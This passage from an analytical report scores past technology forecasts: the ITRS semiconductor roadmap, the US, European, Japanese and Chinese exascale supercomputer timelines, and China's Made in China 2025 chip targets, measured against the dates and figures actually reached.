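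Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second, measured in billions, or gigahertz (GHz). It doubled roughly every 18 months from the late 1980s to 2002. The 2001 ITRS forecast of 28.751 GHz for 2016 implied growth of only 21 percent a year, which was cautious by the standards of the time. Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, was predicting 30 GHz by 2010. The ITRS forecasts were very accurate for a while. The 2001 edition gave 3.99 GHz for 2004, and that November Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor. Ten years later, as Semiconductor Engineering noted, standard commercial processors still hadn't doubled that speed.

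Heat stopped them. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to its capacitance, times the square of its voltage, times its clock speed:

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

When a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink to 0.7 of their previous values, its capacitance also falls to 0.7, voltage squared falls to 0.49, and the clock can run about 1.43 times faster. Power and area per transistor both fall to 0.49, so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. If the voltage stays the same, power per transistor doesn't fall, and twice as many transistors in the same area give off twice the heat. Around 2005 engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, mainly because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current when they are off.

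The error shows in the ITRS voltage forecasts. In 2001 the committee expected high-performance processors to run on 0.6 volts in 2010 and 0.4 in 2016. In 2009 it didn't expect even 0.6 before 2024. The 2001 edition also warned, in its list of design problems, that within 15 years the power of such processors would exceed what their packages could handle by 25 times. Its clock-speed table still listed the speeds transistors could reach if that problem were solved. Chipmakers put several processor cores on each chip instead, and by 2009 the committee had cut its forecast of clock-speed growth to 8 percent a year or less.

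Low-k materials are insulators that go between the wires on a chip. Neighbouring wires store charge like a capacitor, which slows the signal, and an insulator with a lower dielectric constant, k, reduces this effect. The traditional insulator, silicon dioxide, has a k of about 4, and empty space has a k of 1. Engineers can lower k by adding carbon or tiny pores, but porous material is weak, and etching and polishing damage it and raise its k again. The 2001 edition's summary gave only a range of about 2 to 3 for future materials, which is too wide to test the forecast. In the 2009 revision, the wiring group reported a "small slowdown" and said that getting below 2 would probably take air gaps instead of a solid insulator.

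A former low-k researcher criticized the projections more harshly in a comment under a 2014 article in Semiconductor Digest, calling them "completely unrealistic for the past 15 years" and guessing that companies and universities had wasted over a billion dollars on materials that could never have worked. This is one angry insider's account, and it gives no figures to support the billion-dollar estimate. But it suggests a cost of shared roadmaps that the feature-size record doesn't show, because a wrong number in the shared table can lead a whole supply industry to pursue the same unworkable technology.

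EUV lithography has the longest delay of the four that can be dated. In 2001 the lithography group wrote that conventional optical methods would fall short at the 45-nanometre generation, due in 2010, and named EUV and an electron-beam method as possible replacements. In the 2009 edition, EUV was the leading candidate for the 22-nanometre generation, due in 2013. The expected date had moved by only three years, so EUV looked much closer than it had in 2001. Samsung and TSMC brought it into production in 2018 and 2019, nine and ten years after the 2009 edition.

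Some of the reasons were already in print in 2009. EUV light sources had sustained only a sixth to a quarter of the power that factories needed. Each EUV photon carries about 15 times as much energy as a photon from the older machines, so the same dose of light contains far fewer photons and the printed pattern varies more by chance. Nobody had the equipment to inspect the masks, which hold the master patterns, for defects of the required size.

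The planners also underestimated the old technology. Semiconductor Engineering found people announcing the end of optical lithography as early as 1977. In 2001 the ITRS planners expected optical lithography to move to 157-nanometre light within a few years, but chipmakers dropped that too. They stayed at 193 nanometres, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, and printed dense layers in more than one pass. Each improvement made it easier to wait for EUV.

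The last item is the wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of the standard 300-millimetre one, so it should yield more than twice as many chips. The 2001 edition put the change to 450 millimetres at around 2013, 12 years after the previous change in wafer size. In May 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced that they would work towards a pilot line in 2012.

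The 2009 committee officially expected production between 2014 and 2016, following the three companies. The group responsible for wafers based its estimate on the last change of wafer size, when suppliers had needed about seven years between starting development and supplying production. It expected development to start by 2011, which gave 2018. This small reference-class forecast was more cautious than the official one, but it could not allow for cancellation. The colour coding did not reflect that risk either, as the wafer group marked 450-millimetre wafers yellow for 2014, which in ITRS terms meant that a workable solution existed.

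The committee admitted that it didn't know what the main equipment makers were planning. It also admitted that a 450-millimetre factory might cost more than a large 300-millimetre one, which cost about $4 billion and was already more than most companies could afford. At a 2014 industry panel, speakers said economics would decide whether the industry moved to the bigger wafers. About 80 percent of the cost of a wafer then came from machines whose processing time rises with the wafer's area, so a bigger wafer saves little on them. The three companies let the project lapse, and no factory has produced chips on 450-millimetre wafers.

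### Did the roadmap fulfil itself?

Many people in the industry believed that chips kept to the ITRS because everyone was working from it. Suppliers have to deliver trial machines two to three years before production starts, and they can't recover their costs if only one customer is ready. A common date solves that problem by getting customers ready at the same time. The 2009 ITRS described itself as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide for research, and said that seeing it as a self-fulfilling prophecy was valid "to a certain extent", because companies measured themselves against it.

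There is some direct evidence that the roadmap influenced the industry. The 1992 working groups concluded that the industry was spending too little on design, testing and packaging compared with factory processes, and SEMATECH's board ordered new projects in those areas the next year. Gargini, Balestra and Hayashi (2021) make the largest claim, in *Roadmapping of Nanoelectronics for the New Electronics Industry*. By their account, planners saw in the late 1990s that a crucial insulating layer in the transistor would become too thin by 2005, and the ITRS organised a worldwide effort to redesign the device. Manufacturers had the new materials and shapes in production by 2011, in less than half the 25 years that major transistor innovations used to take. They even say that this saved the industry. All three have led roadmapping efforts, and they don't compare the industry with one that had no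 roadmap, but the redesign did overcome the limit that planners had foreseen.

Three facts count against a strong version of the argument. New generations arrived up to three years early, which would not have happened if the published dates had controlled what companies did. Chipmakers had also been raising productivity by 25 to 30 percent a year for nearly three decades before the mid-1990s, so the improvement began before the roadmap. And the industry missed its dates for EUV, low-k materials and 450-millimetre wafers, even though the same committees and tables covered them and the three biggest manufacturers had made a public pledge on the wafers.

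The roadmap seems to have helped chipmakers keep up a pace set by competition, and it most likely worked when each company also had its own reason to hurry. Any chipmaker that shrank its features first gained from it, even if the others were slow, and the shared date made sure that machines were on sale. With 450-millimetre wafers, equipment makers would have paid for most of the redesign, while a handful of customers would have received the savings. Agreeing on a date couldn't fix that problem or make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light sources brighter.

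The feature-size record is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because the people who wrote the dates also ran the factories and built the machines. Their success is closer to a team delivering its own project than to an outsider predicting an event. A ministry or a single company can publish a 15-year table that looks just like the ITRS without having several hundred engineers from rival chipmakers and suppliers working to the same dates. Items that the members couldn't settle among themselves are a better test of their foresight. On those items, the near-term numbers were sometimes very good, but forecasts for ten or more years ahead were wrong by a factor of two in time or seven in performance.

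### The successor and its checks

The ITRS ended in 2015. By then, phone makers and other companies that design whole systems had taken over from chipmakers in deciding what the next chip should do, and shrinking flat circuits was approaching its limits. In 2016 the IEEE, the international society of electrical engineers, launched the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which starts from what those systems need. The IRDS kept the ITRS's 15-year horizon and two-year revision cycle.

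The IRDS describes its contents as "a set of predictions", a label the 2009 ITRS deliberately avoided. Gargini and colleagues say the IRDS follows the industry's progress over a five-year period to verify that its projections match what manufacturers adopt. This is an improvement, provided the published results list promised dates alongside delivered dates and include cancelled items. Gargini's 2023 editorial credits the 2013 ITRS with anticipating nanosheets, a new transistor shape then due in factories in 2024 or 2025. That claim is about the direction of the technology, not the accuracy of the date.

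Five years is also a short time over which to check a 15-year roadmap. The 2001 edition forecast that processors would reach 5.6 GHz in 2006, when Intel's fastest still ran at 3.8 GHz, so a five-year check would have exposed the clock-speed error. It would not have revealed any error in the forecasts for EUV or 450-millimetre wafers, because in 2001 nobody expected either before 2010.

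## The race to build an exascale supercomputer

Governments that promised an exascale supercomputer had less room to argue about definitions than the chipmakers did. An exascale machine can do at least a billion billion ($10^{18}$) calculations per second, a speed called an exaflop and equal to a thousand petaflops. Every June and November since 1993, a group of computer scientists has published the TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by their speed on a benchmark called High Performance Linpack. The benchmark grew out of a test that Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee devised in 1979, and it makes the computer solve an enormous set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. The fastest machine on the current list solved a problem with 37.6 million unknowns, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). By the usual count of operations,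 that took about four and a half hours. The answer can be checked in a small fraction of that time by substituting it back into the equations.

Linpack is a narrow test. The same machine reaches only 1 percent of its Linpack speed on HPCG, a benchmark closer to ordinary scientific programs. But scoring the race mainly requires a test that everyone accepted before it began, and Linpack met that requirement. The ranking's main weakness is that entry is voluntary.

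### Four American dates for one machine

The US Department of Energy buys the largest American scientific computers for its national laboratories. In 2008, when a computer first passed a petaflop, the Pentagon's research agency had experts study whether the country could build one a thousand times faster by 2015. They thought it unlikely, mainly because of power. According to Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *The Road to Exascale* (2021), their best forecast of power use for 2015 was more than three times the goal.

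Two years later, in the spring of 2010, scientists from the laboratories proposed a date anyway. A draft by Stevens, White and colleagues, *A decadal DOE plan for providing exascale applications and technologies*, planned exascale deliveries in 2018 with a power budget of 20 megawatts. The target depended on money the laboratories didn't have, and they spent the next few years forming and dissolving alliances to get it.

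The target dates then slipped. In June 2013 the department told Congress that a machine by 2022 would need $1 billion to $1.4 billion, according to insideHPC's *DOE Report* (2013). That September its officials were briefing advisers on "the 2020 timeframe" (Kusnezov, Binkley and colleagues, *DOE Exascale Initiative*, 2013). By November 2014 the goal was to deploy exascale systems by 2023, according to the department's preliminary plan (Department of Energy, 2014).

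On 3 November 2016 Paul Messina, who ran the department's exascale project, was still presenting 2023 as the date for an exascale machine (Messina, 2016, *The Exascale Computing Project*). Two weeks later the department ratified a faster schedule. In December, *Update on the Exascale Computing Project* (Messina and Lee, 2016) put the first delivery in 2021 and the others in 2022, with a year of contingency in the project's overall schedule. *First US Exascale Supercomputer Now On Track for 2021* (Feldman, 2016) reported that critics inside and outside the department had complained that the old plan would hand the lead to China, Japan or France. The new date was also partly a message to suppliers, as Messina called the change "a signal to the vendor community".

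Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, scored 1.102 exaflops on the Linpack benchmark in the TOP500 list of 30 May 2022. *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (TOP500, 2022) called it the first true exascale machine. Its slip ratio depends on which promise is used to calculate it.

| Promise published | Date promised | Months promised | Months taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
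| April 2010 | 2018 | 105 | 146 | 1.39 |
| June 2013 | 2022 | 114 | 107 | 0.94 |
| November 2014 | 2023 | 109 | 90 | 0.83 |
| December 2016 | 2021 | 60 | 65 | 1.08 |

Frontier was almost three and a half years late against the first target date and five months late against the last. Even five months overstates the delay, because the department promised only delivery in its 2016 plan, and Oak Ridge was already installing the hardware in October 2021. Frontier was early against the 2014 plan, so someone who had read only that plan would conclude that the department pads its schedules.

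This could happen without the department misleading anyone. Each new plan was a reasonable response to what officials knew at the time, and the 2013 date was a good forecast. Dongarra also expected the United States to reach exascale "around 2022", according to the University of Tennessee's *DOE documents challenges in reaching the level of exascale computing* (2014). But each new plan's ratio is counted from that plan's date, so the later ratios leave out the years the programme had already lost. The 2010 row is therefore the one to use for judging the department's foresight, although that forecast also depended on Congress.

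The stated goal also changed. In 2014 the department wanted a hundredfold increase in sustained performance over existing machines. By November 2016 Messina's slides gave the goal as up to fifty times the capability of a 20-petaflop system, which is one exaflop. Oak Ridge's Titan, the fastest American machine in 2014, ran Linpack at 17.6 petaflops, and a hundred times that is 1.76 exaflops. No American machine had a listed score that high until the Livermore laboratory remeasured its El Capitan at 1.809 exaflops for the list described in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). Measured against the hundredfold target, the 2014 plan scores about 1.21 instead of 0.83. The comparison is rough, because the department cared more about performance on scientific programs than on Linpack.

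### Power, money and a supplier

Power worried the planners most. Around 2010, a common estimate was that with ordinary progress an exaflop machine would draw 200 megawatts in 2018, at a cost of roughly a million dollars per megawatt each year. *Exascale Computing Initiative Review* (Reed, Berzins and colleagues, 2015), written for the department, advised treating the 20-megawatt limit as an aspiration because technology was changing too quickly for a fixed rule.

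Frontier came very close to the power target. Its Linpack run drew about 21 megawatts, or 19 megawatts per exaflop, an efficiency of 52.23 billion calculations per second per watt. Oak Ridge had built Titan around graphics processors (GPUs) in 2012, when many people in the field doubted the approach, and GPUs turned out to need much less energy for the arithmetic. Al Geist, the project's chief technology officer, said afterwards that exascale had needed "very incremental steps" and none of the exotic technology in the 2008 study.

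The rest of the 2010 specification was much less accurate. Stevens and colleagues expected 100,000 to a million nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine, and 32 to 64 petabytes of memory. Frontier has 9,408 nodes and, by Dongarra's count, 9.6 petabytes. The planners were right about speed and nearly right about power, but Frontier has less than a third of the memory they expected, which limits the size of the problems scientists can run.

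Money was the other cause. Formal research contracts with chip and computer makers began only in 2012, and the full project in 2016. Nextgov's *DOE appeal* (2013) reported the department's forecast that the country probably wouldn't be first without more funding. That forecast looks deliberately pessimistic, since it came with a request for the funding. It also can't be scored, because it covered only what would happen without more funding, and in 2018 the department committed up to $1.8 billion to exascale hardware.

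The department had planned for Aurora, at Argonne near Chicago, to be first. Argonne ordered it from Intel in 2015 as a 180-petaflop system for 2018. Intel then dropped the processor planned for it, and the department had the machine redesigned as the country's first exascale system, according to TOP500's *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be America's First Exascale System*. The original system counts as a cancelled milestone. In March 2019 Intel and the department promised the new Aurora by 2021, for $500 million, according to Nextgov's *Energy Aims to Launch America's First Exascale Supercomputer by 2021* (2019). Intel fell behind in making the chips, and Aurora passed an exaflop in May 2024, two years and four months after the end of 2021, for a slip ratio of about 1.85.

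Five years after the department chose 2021 as its target date, the machine it had planned for that date was far from ready. The department still roughly met the date because Oak Ridge had ordered Frontier from different suppliers. The 2016 plan had required at least two diverse designs. A roadmap that can be met in two independent ways deserves more trust than one that depends on a single supplier.

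### Europe, France and Japan

In 2015 Reed and colleagues wrote that European plans had "yet to crystalize". The plans took shape in January 2018, when the European Commission proposed EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and its member states that would buy supercomputers, and aimed for exascale machines by 2022 or 2023. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, reached 793 petaflops in June 2025 and 1.000 exaflops that November, becoming the fourth exascale system on the TOP500 and the first outside the United States. Counting from January 2018, with the end of 2023 as the deadline, Europe took 1.32 times as long as planned (the slip ratio).

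EuroHPC didn't choose Jülich as the site for JUPITER until June 2022 or sign the main contract until October 2023, with installation due to begin early the next year. By then it could not meet the original date. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from procurement rather than a shortage of fast chips on the market. The Commission had also wanted European technology, but JUPITER reached its exaflop on Nvidia chips, and the French company SiPearl's processor for another part of the machine wasn't ready.

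Feldman's article also gave 2020 as the date for an exascale machine at France's atomic energy agency. The November 2026 TOP500 list still had no French system above an exaflop, so the ratio is already at least 2.4, counting from that article. Japan planned its machine for 2019 or 2020, then delayed it by at least a year. That machine, Fugaku, took first place in the ranking in 2020 but runs Linpack at 442 petaflops. It passed an exaflop that year on a benchmark that uses lower-precision numbers. Japan has still not met its original milestone on Linpack, the TOP500's measure.

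### China's unlisted machines

China's 13th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2016, aimed at an exascale computer by 2020. Three groups worked on competing designs: the makers of the Sunway and Tianhe supercomputers, and the company Sugon. The Exascale Computing Project (2017), the American programme, claimed in a briefing that China "vastly outspends the US on exascale", though the project had an interest in an alarming comparison. Two years later, *Intel and Energy Department Plan Exascale Aurora Supercomputer by 2021* (Wong, 2019) reported that experts still expected China to reach exascale before the United States or Japan.

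Going by the TOP500, China missed its date by more than five years, as no Chinese exascale machine appeared on the list until June 2026. But when Frontier topped the list in 2022, insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) noted that China "by many accounts" already had two exascale systems running, one of them for more than a year. Neither system had been entered in the TOP500.

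The evidence for the two machines is indirect. Outsiders found them in papers competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award. The winning team in 2021 simulated a quantum circuit on a new Sunway machine, now known as OceanLight, using about 42 million processor cores. They reported 1.2 exaflops with 32-bit numbers and 4.4 with a mixture of shorter formats. A Tianhe-3 also appeared in prize papers. These papers are good evidence that very large machines existed, since entrants had to describe the hardware and show how their programs performed on it. But neither of the OceanLight figures is a Linpack score. The only evidence of one comes from press reports in October 2021 of a run that March at about 1.05 exaflops, and from the work of David Kahaner, the analyst who had followed the Fifth Generation project from Tokyo three decades earlier.

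If OceanLight was running at exascale by May 2021, as the insideHPC report implies, China's slip ratio is at most about 1.09. If only the official list counts, the ratio is 2.1. China trailed the United States by four years on that list, but led by at least one year if the indirect evidence is right. It is much more likely than not that China had at least one exascale machine in 2021, though the exact speed is much less certain.

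American sanctions are the usual explanation for the silence. The US Commerce Department keeps an "entity list" of organisations that American companies can't supply without a licence. It added Sugon in 2019 and several Chinese supercomputing centres and chip designers in April 2021, on the grounds that their machines helped China's military. A TOP500 entry discloses a machine's processor and its manufacturer, which would help anyone drafting further restrictions. Researchers in China have told Dongarra that they lacked permission to enter their machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. He understood that the aim was to avoid American attention.

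The timing mostly fits, though accounts differ on when China stopped submitting. Tom's Hardware puts it around 2021, while Harold, in *China's LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs*, dates the last submission to 2019. Military secrecy may have contributed, since a state has reason not to advertise a computer it uses for weapons research. The machines may also have been too unreliable or inefficient to score well, but that fits poorly with researchers saying they weren't allowed to submit.

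Sanctions probably slowed the programme as well as making it more secretive. Sugon's processors were based on a design by the American company AMD, and its exascale machine was reportedly behind the other two.

China returned to the top of the supercomputer rankings in June 2026, when LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, entered the list with 2.198 exaflops, about 21 percent ahead of El Capitan. Its builders had announced roughly two exaflops in May, and the list confirmed it a few weeks later. Dongarra reports that hardware development began only in 2023, so LineShine isn't one of the machines from the 13th Five-Year Plan, and its result doesn't show how fast those were. Addison Snell, who runs the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that the speed didn't surprise him but the disclosure did. Tom's Hardware suggests two reasons for the disclosure: LineShine reportedly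 had no public funding, and its parts are all Chinese, so Washington has few supplies left to cut off.

LineShine is less impressive for AI, which relies on shorter number formats. It came fourth on a benchmark that uses them, with 7.92 exaflops against 16.7 for El Capitan. It draws 42 megawatts, twice what Frontier drew when it first reached an exaflop, but it is also twice as fast as Frontier was then.

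China has disclosed only some of its supercomputers. It had 63 machines on the TOP500 list in late 2024 and 46 in June 2025, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains Top Spot*. In November 2026 it had 18 and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *全球超算500强新榜单发布 中国超算蝉联榜首* (2026). LineShine kept first place that month, but TOP500 (2026) noted that China had reported no other big system. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 still have no official score.

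## China's and Europe's targets for chip production

Governments that promised to make a larger share of the world's chips had no agreed benchmark for success, unlike those that aimed to build an exaflop supercomputer. Around 2015, China met 41 percent of its own chip demand by one count and 15 percent by another. Much of the disagreement over whether China's plans failed results from that difference.

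### The 2014 guidelines and the Green Book

In June 2014 the Chinese government published guidelines for its chip industry, and a few months later it set up a state investment fund, nicknamed the Big Fund, to finance them. The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025) gives the goals in English. By 2015 the industry was to have sales above 350 billion yuan and large-scale production at 32 and 28 nanometres. By 2020 sales were to be growing by more than 20 percent a year, 16/14-nanometre chips were to be in large-scale production, and the gap with the world's best was to be narrowing. For 2030 the only goal was for the main parts of the industry to reach an advanced international level, which is too vague to score.

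Made in China 2025 came out in May 2015. The Green Book, formally the *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower, 2015), followed that autumn and repeated the 2020 goals almost word for word. The committee added forecasts that chips made in China would meet 41 percent of domestic demand in 2015, 49 percent in 2020 and 75 percent in 2030.

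In the text, those percentages appear under "requirements", next to forecasts of world demand, while the technical goals come under "objectives". But a summary chart repeats the percentages in its "objectives" rows, so there is some basis for calling the 49 percent a target. Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025), in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce, suggested that the plan set no explicit self-sufficiency target for chips because the industry was still at too early a stage.

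The chart comes closer to setting a real target for chipmaking equipment. Chinese-made tools would account for half of those used in 90- to 32-nanometre processes, and later for half of those used in 20- to 14-nanometre processes. The committee also scheduled equipment for 18-inch (450-millimetre) wafers, a size that the ITRS had wrongly forecast.

### Where the 70 percent came from

The best-known target in Made in China 2025, 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025, comes from the State Council's main plan and covers all manufacturing. *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan*, a summary by USITO, an American technology trade group in Beijing, lists parts for aerospace, communications, railways and domestic appliances as examples and gives an interim target of 40 percent by 2020. The South China Morning Post reported that in 2019 Li Yizhong, a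 former industry minister, was still using similar figures for key components in general, 40 percent by 2020 and 75 percent by 2025.

Western analysts then applied the 70 percent figure to chips. IC Insights' *China to Fall Far Short of its "Made-in-China 2025" Goal* (2020) measured China's chip output against it as a target, as did the policy researcher Emily Weinstein in *Is China's semiconductor strategy working?*, a discussion by Inkster, Weinstein and Lee. The Asia Group's consultancy memo *China's Industrial Evolution* (2025) extended the target to "high-tech industries".

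Quoting 70 percent mistakenly presents a committee's market projection as a promise by the Chinese cabinet. The error matters less for the size of the miss. The midpoint between the Green Book's 49 percent for 2020 and its 75 percent for 2030 is 62 percent, and China would have fallen far short of either figure in 2025.

### The scores

Blaugher and colleagues, the US commission staff who scored the whole plan, listed three chip goals and marked all of them as missed. The table lists these goals beside the Green Book's wording and adds the manufacturing goal. The "at least" ratios count time from autumn 2015 to the latest date at which the goal was still unmet.

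| Item, due by the end of 2020 | Scorecard's version | Chinese plan's version | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip demand met at home | 50% | Projection of 49% | 16.6% in 2020 | At least 1.9 |
| Chinese-made chip equipment | 50% | Half of 90–32 nm tools | 16% of all equipment, autumn 2024 | At least 1.7 |
| Share of world market | Over 14% | Projection of 21.3% | 11% of value added, 2022 | At least 1.4 |
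| 16/14 nm production | Not scored | Large-scale production | SMIC, late 2019 | 0.85 |

The world-share row in the scorecard is too lenient. The Green Book gave the industry's share as 14.7 percent for 2015 and 21.3 percent for 2020, so "over 14 percent" looks like the starting figure. China missed even that, although a share of value added isn't the same as a share of sales.

The equipment row also mixes two measures, since the 16 percent covers every kind of tool. TrendForce relayed another estimate, 13.6 percent for 2024. It put Chinese suppliers above 10 percent in etching, cleaning, polishing and the stripping of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer. They were much weaker in lithography. No plausible correction would bring either figure near 50 percent.

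SMIC did better, earning its first revenue from 14-nanometre chips in the last quarter of 2019, a year before the deadline. Those chips brought in only about 1 percent of its wafer sales that quarter, so large-scale production arguably came later. SMIC also hadn't narrowed the gap with TSMC, the leader. TSMC started volume production at 28 nanometres in 2011 and at 16 in 2015. SMIC followed about four years later each time, with 28 nanometres in 2015 and 14 in 2019. *The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap* (Kim and VerWey, 2019) interpreted the Green Book to mean that China would be one to two generations behind by 2020. That year TSMC was producing 5-nanometre chips, three generations ahead of SMIC's.

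### A false starting point

Kim and VerWey, analysts at the US International Trade Commission, mainly criticized the planners for overestimating how competitive China already was, rather than for setting growth rates too high.

The planners appear to have counted every chip made in China as Chinese output, including those from factories owned by Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and TSMC. Foreign companies accounted for most of that output. The planners also assumed that customers in China bought all of it, but foreign-owned factories were exporting large numbers of memory chips. Their figure for Chinese demand included chips that went into exported phones and computers. Kim and VerWey estimated that China's own consumers accounted for about 20 percent of world chip demand, while the 2017 edition of the Green Book used 53 percent.

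By IC Insights' figures, roughly four-fifths of China's shortfall against the Green Book's 2020 target already existed when the book was published. IC Insights put chips made in China at 15.1 percent of the Chinese market in 2014 and 15.7 percent in 2019. Its figure for 2020 was 15.9 percent, 33 points below the Green Book's 49. About 26 of those points come from the gap between the Green Book's starting figure of 41 percent and IC Insights' 15.1. The other 7 are growth that the planners expected but that didn't happen.

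Kim and VerWey suspected that the planners took the figures behind the 41 percent from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and the arithmetic supports them. The 2017 edition gave Chinese output for 2016 as $65.3 billion, which matches the association's total of about 434 billion yuan at that year's average exchange rate. But that total adds together the sales of design, manufacturing and packaging companies. If a Chinese company designs a chip, pays a Chinese factory to make it and pays another company to package it, the association counts some of the value more than once.

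By the association's measure, the plan did fairly well. Sales in 2015 were 361 billion yuan, above the 2014 guidelines' goal of 350 billion. They reached 885 billion yuan in 2020, growing 19.6 percent a year against a goal of more than 20 percent. That was about $128 billion, 50 percent more than the $85 billion the Green Book had projected. In 2020, China's planners could reasonably conclude from their own statistics that they were on schedule, while American analysts saw a share that had hardly moved in six years.

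The 2017 revision should have worried anyone who compared it with the first edition, because the committee lowered its estimate of the current share to 33 percent, for 2016, but raised its projection for 2020 to 58 percent. The required gain rose from 8 points in five years to 25 points in four. In 2019, Kim and VerWey used only the plan's own figures to work out what the new numbers implied. Factories in China would make 57 percent of the world's chips by 2030, and the market outside China would have to almost stop growing for 14 years.

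### The same industry on different measures

Even analysts who agree on the data can choose between several reasonable measures of how China's chip industry stood in 2020.

| Measure | Result for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Output of Chinese-owned factories, as a share of China's market | 5.9% |
| Output of all factories in China, as a share of China's market | 15.9% |
| Sales of Chinese chip companies, wherever the chips were made | $39.8 billion, up from $13 billion in 2015 |
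| Share of the world's wafer capacity | 17%, up from 9% in 2010 |

The first two figures come from IC Insights, as reported by The Elec, a Korean trade publication. Shortly afterwards, the Hoover Institution (2023) put the Chinese-owned share at about 6.6 percent. The sales figures are the American industry association's, as cited by Weinstein, and the capacity figures are from SEMI, the equipment makers' trade body. Company sales are much larger than factory output because many Chinese companies designed chips and paid TSMC to make them.

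The 5.9 percent is the most useful figure for someone worried about sanctions, because foreign owners can withdraw. The capacity share matters more to a rival manufacturer worried about a price war. None of these measures shows whether China can make an advanced AI chip. The Asia Group's figure of under 1 percent self-sufficiency in computing and control chips is more relevant to that question, though its memo doesn't explain how the figure was calculated.

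The same problem affects the scorecards for the whole of Made in China 2025, including Blaugher and colleagues' finding of success in half of ten sectors and the *South China Morning Post*'s finding that 86 percent of individual targets were met. In *Made in China 2025 – successful enough to make an industrial-policy sequel credible*, a commentary for the Berlin China institute MERICS, Mischer (2025) saw strong success in three sectors, moderate success in five and little in two. The Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, a private business school in Beijing, concluded in *Made in China 2025* (2025) that China had met most of the goals. The office of Marco Rubio, then a US senator, found that China led or had made substantial progress in every sector except farm machinery.

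These evaluators had different reasons to see success. Rubio was warning Americans about a rival, and Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, owns the *South China Morning Post*. But most of the disagreement comes from definitions. One example is the Green Book's target for farm machinery, which was 95 percent of the domestic market by 2025.

Boullenois and colleagues rated this target fully achieved because machines made in China, by any company, met about 90 percent of demand. Blaugher and colleagues had nearly the same number but called the result mixed. Mischer put the domestic share at 95 percent. The Asia Group rated the target a failure because the five largest domestic manufacturers held less than a quarter of the market, although the target didn't mention those five.

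The choice of sector boundary also affects how China's record on chips is judged. The Green Book put chips in a broader information technology sector with telecoms equipment, where Huawei and other Chinese companies were already strong. Mischer gave that whole sector a moderate score. Blaugher and colleagues assessed chips separately and found that China had missed all three targets. Assessing chips separately is better for forecasting, because a country's success in selling mobile phone masts has little bearing on when it will make advanced processors.

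### Why electric cars and power equipment did better

In 2015 the planners wanted Chinese companies to sell 3 million electric and hybrid cars a year by 2025. The companies sold 3.5 million in 2021, so they reached the target in six years instead of the planned ten, a slip ratio of about 0.6.

The state had created much of the demand for electric cars. Local governments bought electric buses and taxis, and buyers got rebates, tax exemptions and faster registration. From 2015 to 2019, cars qualified for subsidies only if they had Chinese batteries. Electric cars were also new enough that no foreign company had a long lead. Chinese companies did less well with conventional cars. Boullenois and colleagues found that they missed their targets for fuel-efficient models, and foreign brands still sold about 60 percent of petrol and diesel cars in China in 2024. The government and many of the manufacturers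 were the same, but foreign companies had decades of experience with conventional engines.

Some of the success in electrical equipment came from easy targets. Chinese companies already had over 95 percent of the domestic wind turbine market in 2015, above the planners' 2025 target of 80 percent for new-energy equipment. Solar power is a better example of progress, because China's share of manufacturing rose from 47 percent to at least 80 percent. Chinese companies were still well short in high-end transformers, with 30 to 40 percent of the domestic market in 2022.

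Chips lacked most of these advantages. Beijing couldn't easily make Chinese phone and computer makers buy inferior domestic chips, because exports of those phones and computers were driving the country's growth. For the same reason, it was unwilling to shut out foreign chipmakers that refused to share their best technology, though it had shut out builders of high-speed trains that refused. A slightly worse battery can still sell in a cheaper car, but one unreliable machine among hundreds may leave a chip factory with no working chips to sell.

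Chinese companies did well in the parts of the chip industry that most resemble solar panel manufacturing. Blaugher and colleagues report that China's share of world capacity for older-generation logic chips (28 nanometres and above) rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. This took more than $150 billion of state-led investment by 2024.

### What export controls changed

American export controls came too late to explain why China missed its 2020 chip goals. The United States blacklisted the Chinese chipmaker SMIC only in December 2020, and introduced country-wide controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The earliest restriction that mattered came from the Dutch government, which from 2019 refused to let ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines, deliver one to SMIC. SMIC still reached 14 nanometres, which doesn't require EUV.

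The controls matter much more for the later goals. In 2014 the planners assumed that China would go on trading normally, and they didn't plan to build every machine at home. They even hoped that Chinese chip equipment would "enter the international procurement system". After 2018, as Mischer points out, self-reliance became the main purpose of the policy, so China was pursuing a harder goal than the one it had published.

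SMIC still produced 7-nanometre chips by printing layers in several passes on older machines. The export controls also helped Chinese toolmakers win customers, because chipmakers that had preferred American and Japanese machines could no longer count on getting them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring companies to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers to get permission to build. The Green Book had set 50 percent as a target for 2020. The requirement could raise the domestic share quickly, but the increase would reflect what factories had to buy rather than the quality of the machines.

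### Lithography dates

Lithography is the weakest part of the Chinese supply chain. The Green Book listed three steps: machines for 90-nanometre chips, then immersion machines (with water under the lens), then EUV. A factory needs immersion machines to make 28-nanometre chips or anything more advanced.

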